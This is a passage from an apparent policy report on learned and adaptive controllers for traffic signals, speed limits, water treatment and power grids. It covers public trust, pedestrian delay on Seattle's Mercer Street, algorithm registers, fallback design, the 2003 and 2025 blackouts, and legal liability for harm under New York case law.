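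Congestion can also force drivers to comply, since a driver stuck behind a slow car can't go faster, whatever the sign shows. Zhang and colleagues assume 5% compliance but note that the measured rate could be much higher, because drivers who obey the limit hold back those behind them. In the slow lane, cars joining or leaving the highway have to slow down anyway. Morning traffic also has many stop-and-go waves, and the signs use averages over 90 seconds. Drivers speeding up as they leave a wave may exceed a limit that was right a minute earlier, which could explain some of the difference between morning and afternoon.

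Compliance is therefore weak evidence of trust, and weaker still as evidence about the learned policy, which started on 8 March 2024 and ran for less than two of the eight months. Gu and Han recommend police or automated enforcement during congestion, because drivers may get used to ignoring limits that nobody enforces. Enforcement could raise compliance within days without making anyone trust the signs more.

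Researchers could run a more informative test by checking whether drivers slow down at the signs before a queue, where the limit has dropped to 60 or 50 but the road still looks clear. Drivers who slow down there are acting on information they can't yet check. The cameras on the 4.2-mile stretch already track individual cars, so the test would need no new equipment.

Gu and Han recommend that TDOT regularly survey travellers about delay, safety and support for further investment, and use language models to gauge opinion on social media. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) repeats this advice for other agencies and adds that educating drivers can improve compliance. But a survey about delay and safety would measure satisfaction with the road. To learn about trust in the controller, TDOT would also have to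 ask whether drivers know that a program sets the speed limits and whom to contact about a bad limit.

### A speed limit that drivers can check

Keeping Nashville's posted limits near the real speed of traffic makes them easy to explain, but it rules out some methods of dissolving traffic waves. One such method slows cars well before they reach a jam, so fewer arrive at the back than leave at the front, and the jam shrinks. Zhang and colleagues cite a Dutch system, SPECIALIST, that resolved nearly 80% of the waves it acted on along 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway.

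Drivers under that kind of control may have to slow down on an open road because of a jam that will clear before they reach it. When the method works well, they see little reason for the limit. Nashville's system is simple to explain because the number on each sign is roughly how fast traffic is moving, and it steps down as drivers approach a queue. Drivers who pass signs showing 60, 50, 40 and 30 find out within a couple of miles whether the warning was right.

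TDOT may not have lost much by giving up wave smoothing, which works only if enough drivers slow down on a road that looks clear. The engineers expected few drivers in Nashville to obey. The choice also shows that an agency can make a controller's behavior understandable even if its neural network is not, because drivers need to understand only the rule that the output follows.

Drivers can check whether a warning was accurate, but they can't tell from their own trips whether the signs prevent crashes. Even the two official evaluations could not settle that.

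### Mercer Street

In spring 2017, the Seattle Department of Transportation switched on SCOOT, an adaptive traffic signal system, at 33 junctions around Mercer Street, a congested route to Interstate 5. SCOOT's rules are handwritten, but a learned controller with the same goal would raise the same problem.

The Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) launched its adaptive signal system without an announcement, according to Ostrow (2017) in *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb*, an article for the advocacy site The Urbanist. Carolyn Mawbey, a 68-year-old resident, found she could no longer cross in time and at first thought something was wrong with her. Some walk signals ended early, and others failed to appear for two or more cycles. Ostrow reports waits of more than three minutes. MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians* reports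 that a local television station found most lights gave people 15 to 25 seconds to cross, down from closer to a minute.

SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) explained that the system could detect cars, buses and bicycles, but could detect pedestrians only if they pressed a button. SDOT had shortened the walk signal to improve traffic flow, while keeping the minimum time needed to cross. SDOT also said that pedestrians now had more opportunities to cross Mercer.

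Ostrow complained that the city's before-and-after evaluation left out pedestrians. *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017), a paper by the supplier, Siemens, supports the complaint. The results it lists as shared with the public all concern vehicles, including average speed, travel time and reliability, and do not show that pedestrians were waiting longer. In the best result, an evening trip towards the interstate took 6.2 minutes less.

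After residents took SDOT's director and engineers on a walking tour in May, the city lengthened the walk signal at six junctions. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017) lists increases from 7 seconds to 15 at three of them and from 7 to 40 at the other three. Over the next two weeks, SDOT saw no harm to travel times on Mercer.

That was possible because these crossings run alongside Mercer, over its side streets, so people can use them while Mercer's traffic has a green light. The short walk signals at those six junctions had apparently not helped drivers. The software had to give pedestrians a minimum time, but its goal did not reward giving them more.

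### Five seconds for drivers, a minute for pedestrians

Crossing Mercer itself is a harder problem, because its traffic has to stop. Suppose a crossing stops the cars on a main road for 30 seconds in every cycle: 10 seconds of walk signal, then 20 seconds for people to finish crossing. If people arrive at random, the average wait for each group is

r² / 2C

where C is the length of the cycle and r is how much of it the group spends facing a stop signal. For drivers, r is 30 seconds. For pedestrians it is C − 10, since anyone who misses the walk signal waits for the next one. (The formula ignores the time a queue of cars takes to get moving.) With 1,200 drivers and 300 pedestrians an hour, the results are:

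| Cycle | Average wait, drivers | Average wait, pedestrians | Everyone's waiting, per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| 120 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 50.4 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 180 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 80.3 seconds | 7.5 hours |

A program that minimises vehicle delay will set the longest signal cycle it is allowed. Lengthening the cycle from 60 to 180 seconds saves each driver 5 seconds but makes each pedestrian wait about a minute longer. If the program weights everyone's time equally, the best cycle is about 61 seconds, even though drivers outnumber pedestrians four to one.

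Training a policy would not remove the conflict. The reward that Kwesiga and colleagues used for their simulated crossroads counts only vehicle delay, so a policy trained on it would not be rewarded for shortening pedestrians' waits. The agency has to decide whose time counts, and then needs either sensors that count those people or a rule that protects them without sensors. In the Cambridge trial, pedestrians benefited when the system gave them priority.

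In 2021 Seattle adopted a policy of longer crossing times, shorter waits and automatic walk signals, which come on even if no sensor has detected a pedestrian. SDOT (2021) described the policy as centred on its most vulnerable travellers. SDOT's *Pedestrian Signal Timing Policy* (2021) also states the link in the table above, that the longest a pedestrian will have to wait for a walk signal is the length of the cycle.

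Measurement of pedestrian delay improved less. Ostrow reported in 2017 that SDOT was willing to include this delay in future evaluations. A coalition that included The Urbanist later asked for no new adaptive signals until the technology could measure and reduce it. Packer (2019) reported in *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way* that advocates had by then noticed an improvement on Mercer, but that the city was going ahead on a second street before pedestrian detection was ready.

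In 2025 SDOT tested a different adaptive system at six signals near the University of Washington. Average vehicle delay fell from 15.5 to 13.7 seconds, according to the final report, the Federal Highway Administration's *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025). The test was also meant to show whether pedestrian delay stayed the same, but the report concludes that this could not be measured meaningfully because every green light now brings a walk signal automatically. That reason is unconvincing, because pedestrians who get a turn in every cycle still have to wait for the other phases to finish, and an adaptive system changes how long those phases last.

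The same report puts the benefits at 29 times the cost over five years and 37 times over ten. Those ratios come from comparing three weekdays with the system off to three with it on, and they count only people in cars and trucks. Southbound buses took 40 seconds (48%) longer in the morning, though the report suggests that the number of passengers getting on and off may explain such changes. The report's summary states that automatic walk signals led to fewer conflicts than signals that respond to detected pedestrians, but its table of measures lists conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles as "not able to measure".

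### What a public register can show

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, and these can include traffic control. San José says its register covers approved AI systems that affect the public. One published review covers software that helps buses get through traffic lights. A learned model predicts when a bus will reach each junction, and the system then requests an early or longer green light. The supplier retrains the model every week, according to the city's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*.

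The department's answers to the City of San José review are unusually candid. It says that the public gets no advance notice and that operators and residents "won't know when something is not working", though they might notice a bus waiting a long time or a signal flashing. It names longer waits for vehicles on side streets as the likely harm. Staff can switch the system off, and buses then wait at the lights as they did before.

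The review is useful because it shows that the city's condition for approving the system leaves a gap. Staff must keep monitoring bus travel times, but that measure cannot detect the side-street delays that the department itself predicted. The answers also state that individuals "will not interact with the LYT system or traffic signal", which overlooks people waiting at red lights. When the department filled in the form, the system covered 121 junctions on two bus routes. By 31 October 2025 it served every route, under a plan for 671 signals, according to the City of San José's *Centralized Transit Signal Priority*. The city also tells residents there that the system uses AI.

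What a register includes depends on what counts as AI. Under the City of San José handbook, staff should look for technology that uses data to make predictions or decisions, or that suppliers market as "adaptive". These criteria would cover both SCOOT and a learned policy, which makes sense for residents because either can make them wait. But only systems the city rates as medium or high risk need a full review.

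Entries in the Dutch national register can contain very little information. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)* covers Amsterdam's smart traffic lights, which can give some traffic priority over the rest. It rates them "low impact", leaves the impact assessment field blank and lists them as out of use. Despite that rating, the city gave the lights up over a privacy concern, as PONT Data&Privacy's *Amsterdam will not use intelligent traffic lights for now* (2025) explains. The lights count traffic by contacting road users' phones, usually without the owners noticing, and the Dutch data protection authority had objected.

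The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Traffic information system* gives the same rating to an Amsterdam system that also controls barriers, and it too leaves the impact assessment field blank. The register's *intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, for the province of Brabant, describes "autonomous and automatic control" of junctions and also lists no impact assessment. These entries do not establish whether any of the controllers is learned, which a resident might want to know.

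Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Algoritme intelligente verkeersregel installatie* comes closer to what people at a junction need. It explains that the province's priority framework and local conditions determine how much priority each kind of road user gets. A pedestrian who thinks the wait is too long can then challenge the framework, a political document, without understanding the software.

### Cameras, code and consultation

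Privacy rules often give the public more detail about a system's sensors than about its control. On Mercer Street, some of the travel times came from roadside units that pick up Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. SDOT's *Surveillance Impact Report* on their maker, Acyclica, discusses privacy and civil liberties and cites an outside security audit from 2015. Seattle residents could therefore read about the device that timed the cars, but the city's published results did not include how long people waited to cross.

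The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* explains past decisions on technology, including rejections. The published rejections show that the city's review does turn some technology down, which gives people more reason to rely on its approvals. But people can also object to a traffic signal for reasons other than privacy. For example, a camera that stores no faces can still supply data to a program that makes pedestrians wait three minutes.

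Published code is harder for most people to read than San José's register answers, but it lets outsiders test the controller, which those answers don't. An outside engineer can use the code and sample data from Nashville to reproduce the posted limits step by step. Drivers could benefit if a university or newspaper used the code to check TDOT's claims. Such a check would be the kind of indirect evidence that O'Neill recommends.

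Both forms of disclosure assume that the agency understands what it has bought. In the University of Washington pilot, SDOT staff could see when the system detected cyclists and pedestrians incorrectly, but often could not tell whether the hardware, the software or the data was at fault. The Federal Highway Administration report calls such systems "black boxes" and recommends that agencies insist on detailed logs. A city without these logs has to rely on its supplier for what it tells the public.

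Consultation can reveal problems that none of these documents would contain. On Mercer, engineers who joined a single walk saw a crowd wait through several cycles without getting a walk signal. If SDOT had held that walk before the launch, or tried the settings at one junction first, it could have fixed the 7-second signals before thousands of people had to use them. Its 2021 policy now lists community requests as a reason to review a signal's timing, so residents no longer have to wait for the next rebuild.

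### Does silence count as trust?

If no drivers complained when the learned policy took over the signs in Nashville, they may have been content, or they may not have known that anything had changed. People can rely on a controller they don't know exists, as they rely on the pumps behind a kitchen tap, but they haven't judged whether it deserves trust.

Nobody has time to investigate every signal and treatment plant, so most people reasonably leave it to an agency and its inspectors. But their silence then adds no independent evidence about the systems. If the agency treats that silence as approval while the public assumes the agency has checked, each is relying on a check the other may not have made.

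A lack of complaints can also hide harm. Mawbey first blamed her own walking speed, and Ostrow saw other people give up and take a different route. None of that would appear in a complaints log. Before the recent pilot, SDOT's engineers normally looked into a poorly performing signal only after a complaint or during a scheduled retiming. They now get automatic alerts when performance drops on the pilot's corridors, but only for the kinds of performance the software measures.

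Public acceptance is stronger evidence of trust when people know about the controller and have seen an objection lead to a change. What happened on Mercer Street after the complaints is therefore better evidence about SDOT than an unnoticed launch would have been. The city lengthened the walk signals within weeks of the tour, but eight years later it evaluated another adaptive system without measuring how long pedestrians waited.

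## What happens when control fails

Pedestrians on Mercer Street could tell something was wrong with the signals, but many failures are not visible to people on the street or at home. A person or a program first has to detect the failure. The equipment then needs a fallback, meaning another way to keep running. Investigators work out what happened, and the agency repairs the controller or withdraws it.

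As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a crash, a power cut or unsafe water to a learned controller. The best evidence on failure comes from conventional systems, including the blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Investigators of those blackouts found weaknesses in alarms, backups and rules that could also affect learned controllers.

### From a dead camera to flashing lights

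A failed camera on a side street may report an empty road. If an actuated signal's software detects the fault, it can give the side street a green in every cycle, as if a car were always waiting. This wastes a few seconds but strands nobody. The crossroads policy that Kwesiga and colleagues trained chooses the next green partly from the number of vehicles in each lane, so a false count of zero could keep the side street on red for a long time. The policy receives the same input from a failed camera as from an empty street, so a separate check has to detect when a normally busy lane has shown no cars for an hour. A fixed maximum wait can protect drivers until then.

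If a junction loses contact with the computer that runs the policy, the equipment in the roadside cabinet can switch to stored timings or to ordinary vehicle actuation. This may happen often. The 5G crossings in Salford would have used stored timings 39% of the time if they had switched to them whenever the cameras' connection was poor. If a city stops updating its stored timings because the policy adapts by itself, its junctions will eventually fall back on timings that no longer suit the traffic.

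The most dangerous fault in a traffic signal is showing green to two streams of traffic that cross. A conflict monitor, a separate device in the signal cabinet, detects this from the power reaching the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights. The monitor needs no traffic data, so it works the same way whether a clock or a neural network controls the signals.

| Failure | Fallback | What must still work |
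|---|---|---|
| One detector | Assume that a car is waiting | Fault detection and the local controller |
| Data link or policy | Stored timings or vehicle actuation | The local controller and, for actuation, its detectors |
| Conflicting greens | Flashing lights | The conflict monitor and the power supply |
| Power supply | Drivers give way, or police direct traffic | Nothing at the junction |

Each fallback generally moves traffic less well than the one above it but depends on less equipment. Spanish drivers had to rely on the fallback in the last row in 2025, when traffic lights, metros and hospitals lost power, as Ara's *The unfinished puzzle of the great blackout* (2026) recounts.

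### Returning a plant or a grid to conventional control

At a waterworks, an operator can switch off the learned controller and set the coagulant dose by hand. To choose the dose, the operator can run a jar test, stirring different amounts of coagulant into samples of river water to see which clears best. But changing the dose does not fix water that has already received the wrong one. A reserve of treated water, which the Ten States Standards require at unattended plants, would give operators at any plant time to correct the mistake.

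The pump also needs a default in case the software crashes. Holding the last dose is reasonable for an hour on a calm river, but not when a storm is filling the river with silt. Stopping the pump while water keeps flowing could be worse. A safer design would switch to a dose that operators chose in advance for those conditions, or stop both the water and the pump.

Power grids have an advantage when a learned controller fails because conventional voltage control works in layers. If the learned policy only sets targets, local voltage regulators can keep the voltage near the last targets after the policy stops. In the East China tests, the policy ran on top of the province's existing automatic control, so switching it off would increase losses by only about 1%. If the policy had replaced that system, operators would have much less to fall back on.

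A fallback must be safe without the learned part, since otherwise one fault can disable both. Suppose a controller fails once every m years on average, and its fallback doesn't work in a fraction q of those cases. If the two failures are unrelated, both fail together once every

m / q years

If a controller fails every 2 years on average and its fallback fails 1% of the times it is needed, both will fail together about once in 200 years. If the fallback fails 20% of the time, that rises to once in 10 years. An agency that never tests its fallback can't know which figure is closer, and testing it may do more for safety than improving the controller's policy.

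The formula underestimates the risk when the failures share a cause. In Nashville, the old rule-based program would be an obvious fallback if the learned policy crashed, but it would not help with a false radar reading, because both programs use the same radar.

### What happens if nobody practises

When a controller rarely fails, operators get little practice working without it. If a controller fails every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew deals with a failure about once in ten years. Some operators could therefore spend a whole career without setting a chemical dose by hand during a flood.

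Regular drills would be fairly cheap. If Drayton Valley's controller really saves 13% of the coagulant, running the plant by hand for one day in 30 would reduce the saving to about 12.6%. The drills should include bad river conditions, in a simulator or on recorded data if necessary, because operators learn little about handling a flood from practising in calm conditions.

During Spain's recovery from the 2025 blackout, some of the power stations in the recovery plans were unavailable, so operators had to use others. After a total blackout, operators can't reconnect everything at once. They begin with stations that can start without electricity from the grid, then gradually add other stations and customers, keeping supply and demand in balance. According to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026), the regulator, the CNMC, judged the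 recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process. The CNMC now wants Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, to keep scheduled outages at the stations in the plans from coinciding.

The recovery worked despite the lack of a full test, partly because the people in charge could find substitutes. An operator who has spent ten years watching a controller may be less able to do that.

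### Ohio, 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced its start to Ohio. The alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy, which normally alerted operators when a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit, had stalled there while processing an alarm.

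| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last known alarm |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
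| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | A fourth line disconnects, and failures begin to cascade |

The backup failed because it ran the same program with the same fault. A standby copy of a learned controller would have the same weakness if it ran the same policy on the same bad data.

After the restart, diagnostics showed every expected process running, so IT staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room that the alarms were working, and they had not told the operators about the server failures.

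FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Some paper charts had also gone flat because the pens kept drawing the last valid measurement, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. Neighbouring grid companies phoned with warnings, but one operator dismissed a report of a line trip as wrong or irrelevant.

A test alarm every five minutes would have exposed the fault by about 14:19, 46 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. Learned controllers need a similar test. If the Nashville software froze with every sign at 70, the signs would look the same as they do on an empty road. The control room could require each decision to include the time of the latest measurement it used, and raise an alarm when that time stopped advancing.

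NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and held responsible the people and organisations whose decisions had allowed the failures. The three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load when they failed, because FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. An investigation of a learned controller should likewise go beyond "the policy chose the wrong dose" and find out who set the limits, who tested that version and who was meant to notice the error.

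FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But operators who did not know how badly the grid was deteriorating had little reason to take such a drastic step.

In December 2003, before the inquiry ended, the federal energy regulator ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of the state's grid, according to FERC's *Power Blackout*. The task force published its final report in April 2004. The first of its 46 recommendations was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules, which NERC now writes.

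### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that European law requires an expert panel to investigate an incident this serious. The panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies unaffected by the blackout, but Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and its regulator, the CNMC, also had members on the panel.

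Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Shortly before the blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on some lines, so the voltage rose.

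In its final findings, the Expert Panel (2026) described no single root cause but several weaknesses that combined:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 10 units at full output would absorb only 5 at half output, even if the voltage was rising.
- Conventional power stations were supposed to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and missing the target cost them nothing. The rules also did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes.
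- Operators had to switch shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of this capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. This left little room before power plants disconnected to protect themselves.

Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect.

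Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal then cut off customers. This helps when a grid is short of power, but it could not stop the voltage from rising, and reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage further. Ohio's operators had a suitable fallback and didn't use it, whereas this one started automatically but suited a different kind of failure.

The reactors also show that handing control back to people is not always safer. The collapse took seconds, which is too little time for anyone to weigh up a manual switching operation. Fast automatic control might have helped, but it would not have required a learned controller. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that renewable plants could have supported the voltage if the rules had required it. Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap in the rules and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

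### Who was to blame in Spain?

The Expert Panel did not assign liability, and both sides have used the technical evidence to defend themselves. Red Eléctrica (2026) said the panel's report showed that it "did not fail". It blamed incorrect disconnections and conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power. It cited simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout did not happen if the stations absorbed more reactive power.

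The power companies' association, aelēc, blames Red Eléctrica for the blackout. According to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025), a study the association commissioned found that Andalusia had only 117 of a possible 1,550 units of absorption capacity available that day. The study concluded that running more conventional stations from the morning could have prevented the blackout. The association's president was still blaming Red Eléctrica in June 2026, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

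The two accounts are partly compatible. If the operator scheduled too few stations and some of those stations then underperformed, both problems contributed to the shortage.

In April 2026 the CNMC opened a series of sanction cases. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* reported that they covered a possible "very serious" breach by Red Eléctrica and the management of 19 power plants. But the CNMC (2026) said that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to any company, and some concern practices on other days. In May, Red Eléctrica (2026) asked the regulator to drop the case against it, arguing that the accusations were too vague to answer and that the CNMC had a conflict of interest.

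By October the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The first proposed fines, reported on 3 December 2026, were for minor breaches, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). Only three cases involve alleged very serious breaches, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

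Repairs did not have to wait for these cases. The panel finished its technical work in under 11 months, and Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reported that a new voltage-control service was already in place. Separating the technical inquiry from the sanctions also gives companies somewhat less reason to withhold evidence from engineers, though a damaging finding can still be used against them.

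Investigators would need the exact version of a learned controller's policy, the measurements it received, the action it chose and any change the safety guards made to that action. With a frozen policy, they could replay the incident and test another controller in its place, much as the panel's members tested what would have happened if power stations had behaved differently. For a controller that keeps learning, they would also need saved copies of its weights, because a later version might not reproduce the mistake.

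### Why are there no known incidents?

The small number of deployments could alone explain why there are no known accidents. If all the live systems had run for a combined 15 years without a serious failure, the rule used earlier for functional safety would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once every five years per system, and few agencies would accept a water plant that failed that often.

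Even this depends on someone recognising and reporting a failure. If a driver hits the back of a queue on Interstate 24, the crash record may not include what the last sign showed, let alone which program chose it. Many crashes on the highway never reach the official databases.

Duties to report failures usually depend on how bad the outcome was, not on the kind of controller. A blackout leads to an inquiry, but a learned controller that wastes 1% more energy or keeps drivers on a side street waiting for three minutes probably won't. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the main deployments are all outside the EU.

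Agencies could publish records of less serious events, such as each time a controller switched to its fallback, with the reason and duration. These events are much more common than accidents, so a few months of records could reveal more than several years without an accident. A low count would also need checking, since a controller that never detects its own faults would report none.

### Systems that agencies switched off

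A control system can also fail without an accident, when the agency stops finding it worth the trouble. In a survey of 45 agencies published in 2010, 44 had installed adaptive traffic signals, which used handwritten rules. Five had since shut them down, although one kept a few signals running. A sixth had removed its system after a trial.

None of the six agencies gave an accident as the reason. One had lost funding and staff while construction crews were removing its detectors. Others had badly placed detectors, poor communications or a system that clashed with ramp meters. Only one reported seeing no benefit, and it also had hardware and software problems.

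Six of the 44 agencies that answered the survey (14%) had abandoned their adaptive signals, but agencies that had done so had less reason to answer. Eight of the 42 North American agencies contacted did not reply. If all eight had abandoned their systems, the share would be 27%. FHWA said in 2012 that agencies had switched off a significant number of systems early, which is consistent with a share between 14% and 27%.

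About 90% of agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions would install the same system again, compared with 47% of those with fewer. Large systems tend to get more staff and more attention from suppliers. The weaker result for small systems is a warning for learned signals, because the English trials covered only a handful of junctions at a time.

Agencies that use adaptive signals need fewer people to maintain equipment and more who understand how the system makes decisions, but over a quarter of those surveyed had five or fewer signal staff. Some users complained that the system was a "black box" and struggled to explain how it worked, even though engineers had written its rules. A learned policy could make a small agency even more dependent on its supplier. One agency in the survey had already seen a manufacturer discontinue its hardware.

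Most users in the survey did not think their systems had got worse over time. This is hard to reconcile with VivaCity's claim that SCOOT's performance often declines by up to 30%, but an agency with few staff might not have measured a gradual decline.

No comparable count of abandoned systems seems to have appeared since. The 2023 survey of US highway agencies counted the agencies using adaptive signals but not those that had stopped. Recent cases suggest that maintenance is still a problem, as in Seattle's 2025 pilot, and that there are new reasons to withdraw systems, such as the privacy objection in Amsterdam.

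The end of a learned-signal trial can attract even less attention, because a pilot that stops on schedule doesn't look like a failure. If the learned controller no longer runs the Salford junction, VivaCity hasn't explained why in its published accounts.

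## Who answers for harm: agencies, suppliers and operators

Suppose a New York highway agency buys a learned speed-limit controller that works like Nashville's. One radar unit has been stuck for three days and reports fast traffic no matter how slowly cars are moving. On a weekday morning a queue forms beside it, but the sign shows 70 mph, because the policy and its safety guards both rely on that radar. A driver who has just passed the sign runs into the last car in the queue and seriously injures its driver, Ruth.

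There is no known real case like this, so the closest court decisions concern ordinary traffic signals and the operation of a dam.

| Whom Ruth might sue | What she would have to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver who hit her | Careless driving | The sign gave no warning |
| The highway agency | It planned or maintained the system badly enough to be liable | Experts approved the design, and nobody knew about the radar |
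| The control-room staff's employer | A competent operator would have stepped in | Staff followed their instructions |
| The supplier | The software was defective or carelessly made | The agency's radar was at fault |

### Proving what the sign showed

In *Schreiber-Cross v State of New York* (2006), the New York Court of Claims set out what someone must prove when suing the state over a faulty signal. They must show that a dangerous condition existed, and that the state created it, or knew or should have known about it, and did not fix it within a reasonable time. They must also show that the condition caused the crash and that the crash caused a loss.

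That claim failed at the first step. Bryan Cross, a passenger, died in a crash at a Long Island junction in 2002, and his family blamed the signal, which they said showed green in both directions. The signal was flashing, with yellow for the main road, and no witness could establish that the side street had a green light. A state employee explained that a plug inside the signal sets the colour of each flashing light, and that nobody makes a green plug. The hardware could not flash green, so the judge had good reason to doubt the one witness who remembered seeing it do so.

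A fixed limit can protect drivers, and it can also protect an agency in court because it is simple evidence of what the system could not have done. It would not help the agency against Ruth, since the guards allow 70.

According to *Analysis at a Traffic Signal*, a forensic engineering paper, engineers reconstruct crashes at ordinary signals using malfunction logs, repair records and the timing of each phase. Ruth would also need the controller's records, which the agency and the supplier hold. If they have not kept those records, she may be unable to show even that the sign read 70.

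### The agency's plans and its maintenance

New York's leading case on signal timing, *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), concerned a four-second interval between the end of one road's green light and the start of the other's. In 1955, two cars collided at a junction in Buffalo, and one crushed Pauline Weiss against a fire hydrant. Weiss argued that the city had made the interval too short. A jury held the city alone responsible, but the New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict by four votes to three.

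Buffalo's Board of Safety had studied traffic at the junction and settled on four seconds. The majority held that a jury should not override the judgment of a public body that had "entertained and passed on the very same question of risk". A city is liable for such a plan only if it made the plan without adequate study or the plan had no reasonable basis. This immunity does not cover careless maintenance. The city must also keep reviewing its plan, and can be liable if it ignores later accidents or changes at the junction.

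Chief Judge Desmond, dissenting in the New York Court of Appeals, doubted that timing one traffic light was the kind of high-level policy that courts should leave alone. He argued that Buffalo did not have to install a signal, but that once it had, it had to run it carefully.

Ruth's best argument against the agency is the stuck radar unit, because repairing equipment is maintenance. The agency would reply that nobody had told it about the fault, but *Duncan v Town of Greece* (2025) suggests that this may not be enough. In that case, a pipe broke and let a signal rotate by 90 degrees, so that drivers in each direction could see a green. A conflict monitor would not have caught this, because the correct lamps had power. The county showed that it had not known about the fault. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Plaintiff Alleged a Defectively Maintained and/or Installed Traffic Signal*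 (2025), the appeal court still revived the claims that the county had failed to maintain the junction and had created the danger. The court also left open whether a jury could infer negligence from the accident itself.

The agency has a stronger defence if Ruth attacks the design, for example because it had no check that compared the radar with the cameras. If the agency's engineers had considered false readings and decided that the existing checks were enough, *Weiss* would probably protect that decision. If nobody had considered them, the agency would have made no judgment about that risk, and a court would have nothing to defer to. A supplier's study might not count as the agency's own judgment unless officials had examined it.

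The policy's choice of 70 is harder to classify. A court could treat it as one result of an approved plan, like a single change of the lights in Buffalo, or as part of the daily running of the road, which *Weiss* does not protect. The first view fits a frozen policy that the agency tested before release. It is a much weaker fit for a policy that keeps learning, because no official has approved the version that made the choice.

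The court in *Weiss* also gave weight to the signal's record of an estimated 1,521,705 changes without a known accident. By the rule used earlier for functional safety, this shows with 95% confidence that the accident rate was below about one in 500,000 changes. A similar count would be weaker evidence of safety for a learned controller, because it can accumulate quickly and mostly in easy conditions. Nashville's signs, for example, make that many choices in eight days, most of them when the road is clear.

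Agencies sometimes dispute who designed a system. In *Cook v Silva* (2026), the family of a cyclist killed in Manhattan argued that the city and state had wrongly given cyclists and turning cars a green light at the same time. The New York Appellate Division refused to dismiss the case against the city, because the extent of the city's role in designing the signal was a question for trial. Such disputes would be more complicated for a system built by a university, run by a state and connected to a contractor's software.

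The agency would still be responsible if it hired a supplier. In *Batten v City of New York*, a case about a crosswalk signal hidden behind leaves, the appeal court repeated that the city has a "nondelegable duty" to keep its roads reasonably safe. Ruth could therefore sue the agency even if its contractor should have repaired the radar.

The agency would also blame the driver who hit her. New York drivers must treat a broken signal as a stop sign, and the village of Bronxville cited this rule when it defended itself over a missing traffic light in the Westchester County Supreme Court (2025). The argument is weaker for a wrong speed limit, because any driver can see that a dark signal has failed, while a sign wrongly showing 70 looks normal.

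### When a utility cuts the power

Suppose instead that an error by a learned voltage controller caused an outage, and Ruth's crash happened at a junction where the signals had gone dark. Electric utilities in the United States usually sell power under a tariff, a set of terms that a regulator approves. Tariffs often limit liability for outages to gross negligence, which means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake.

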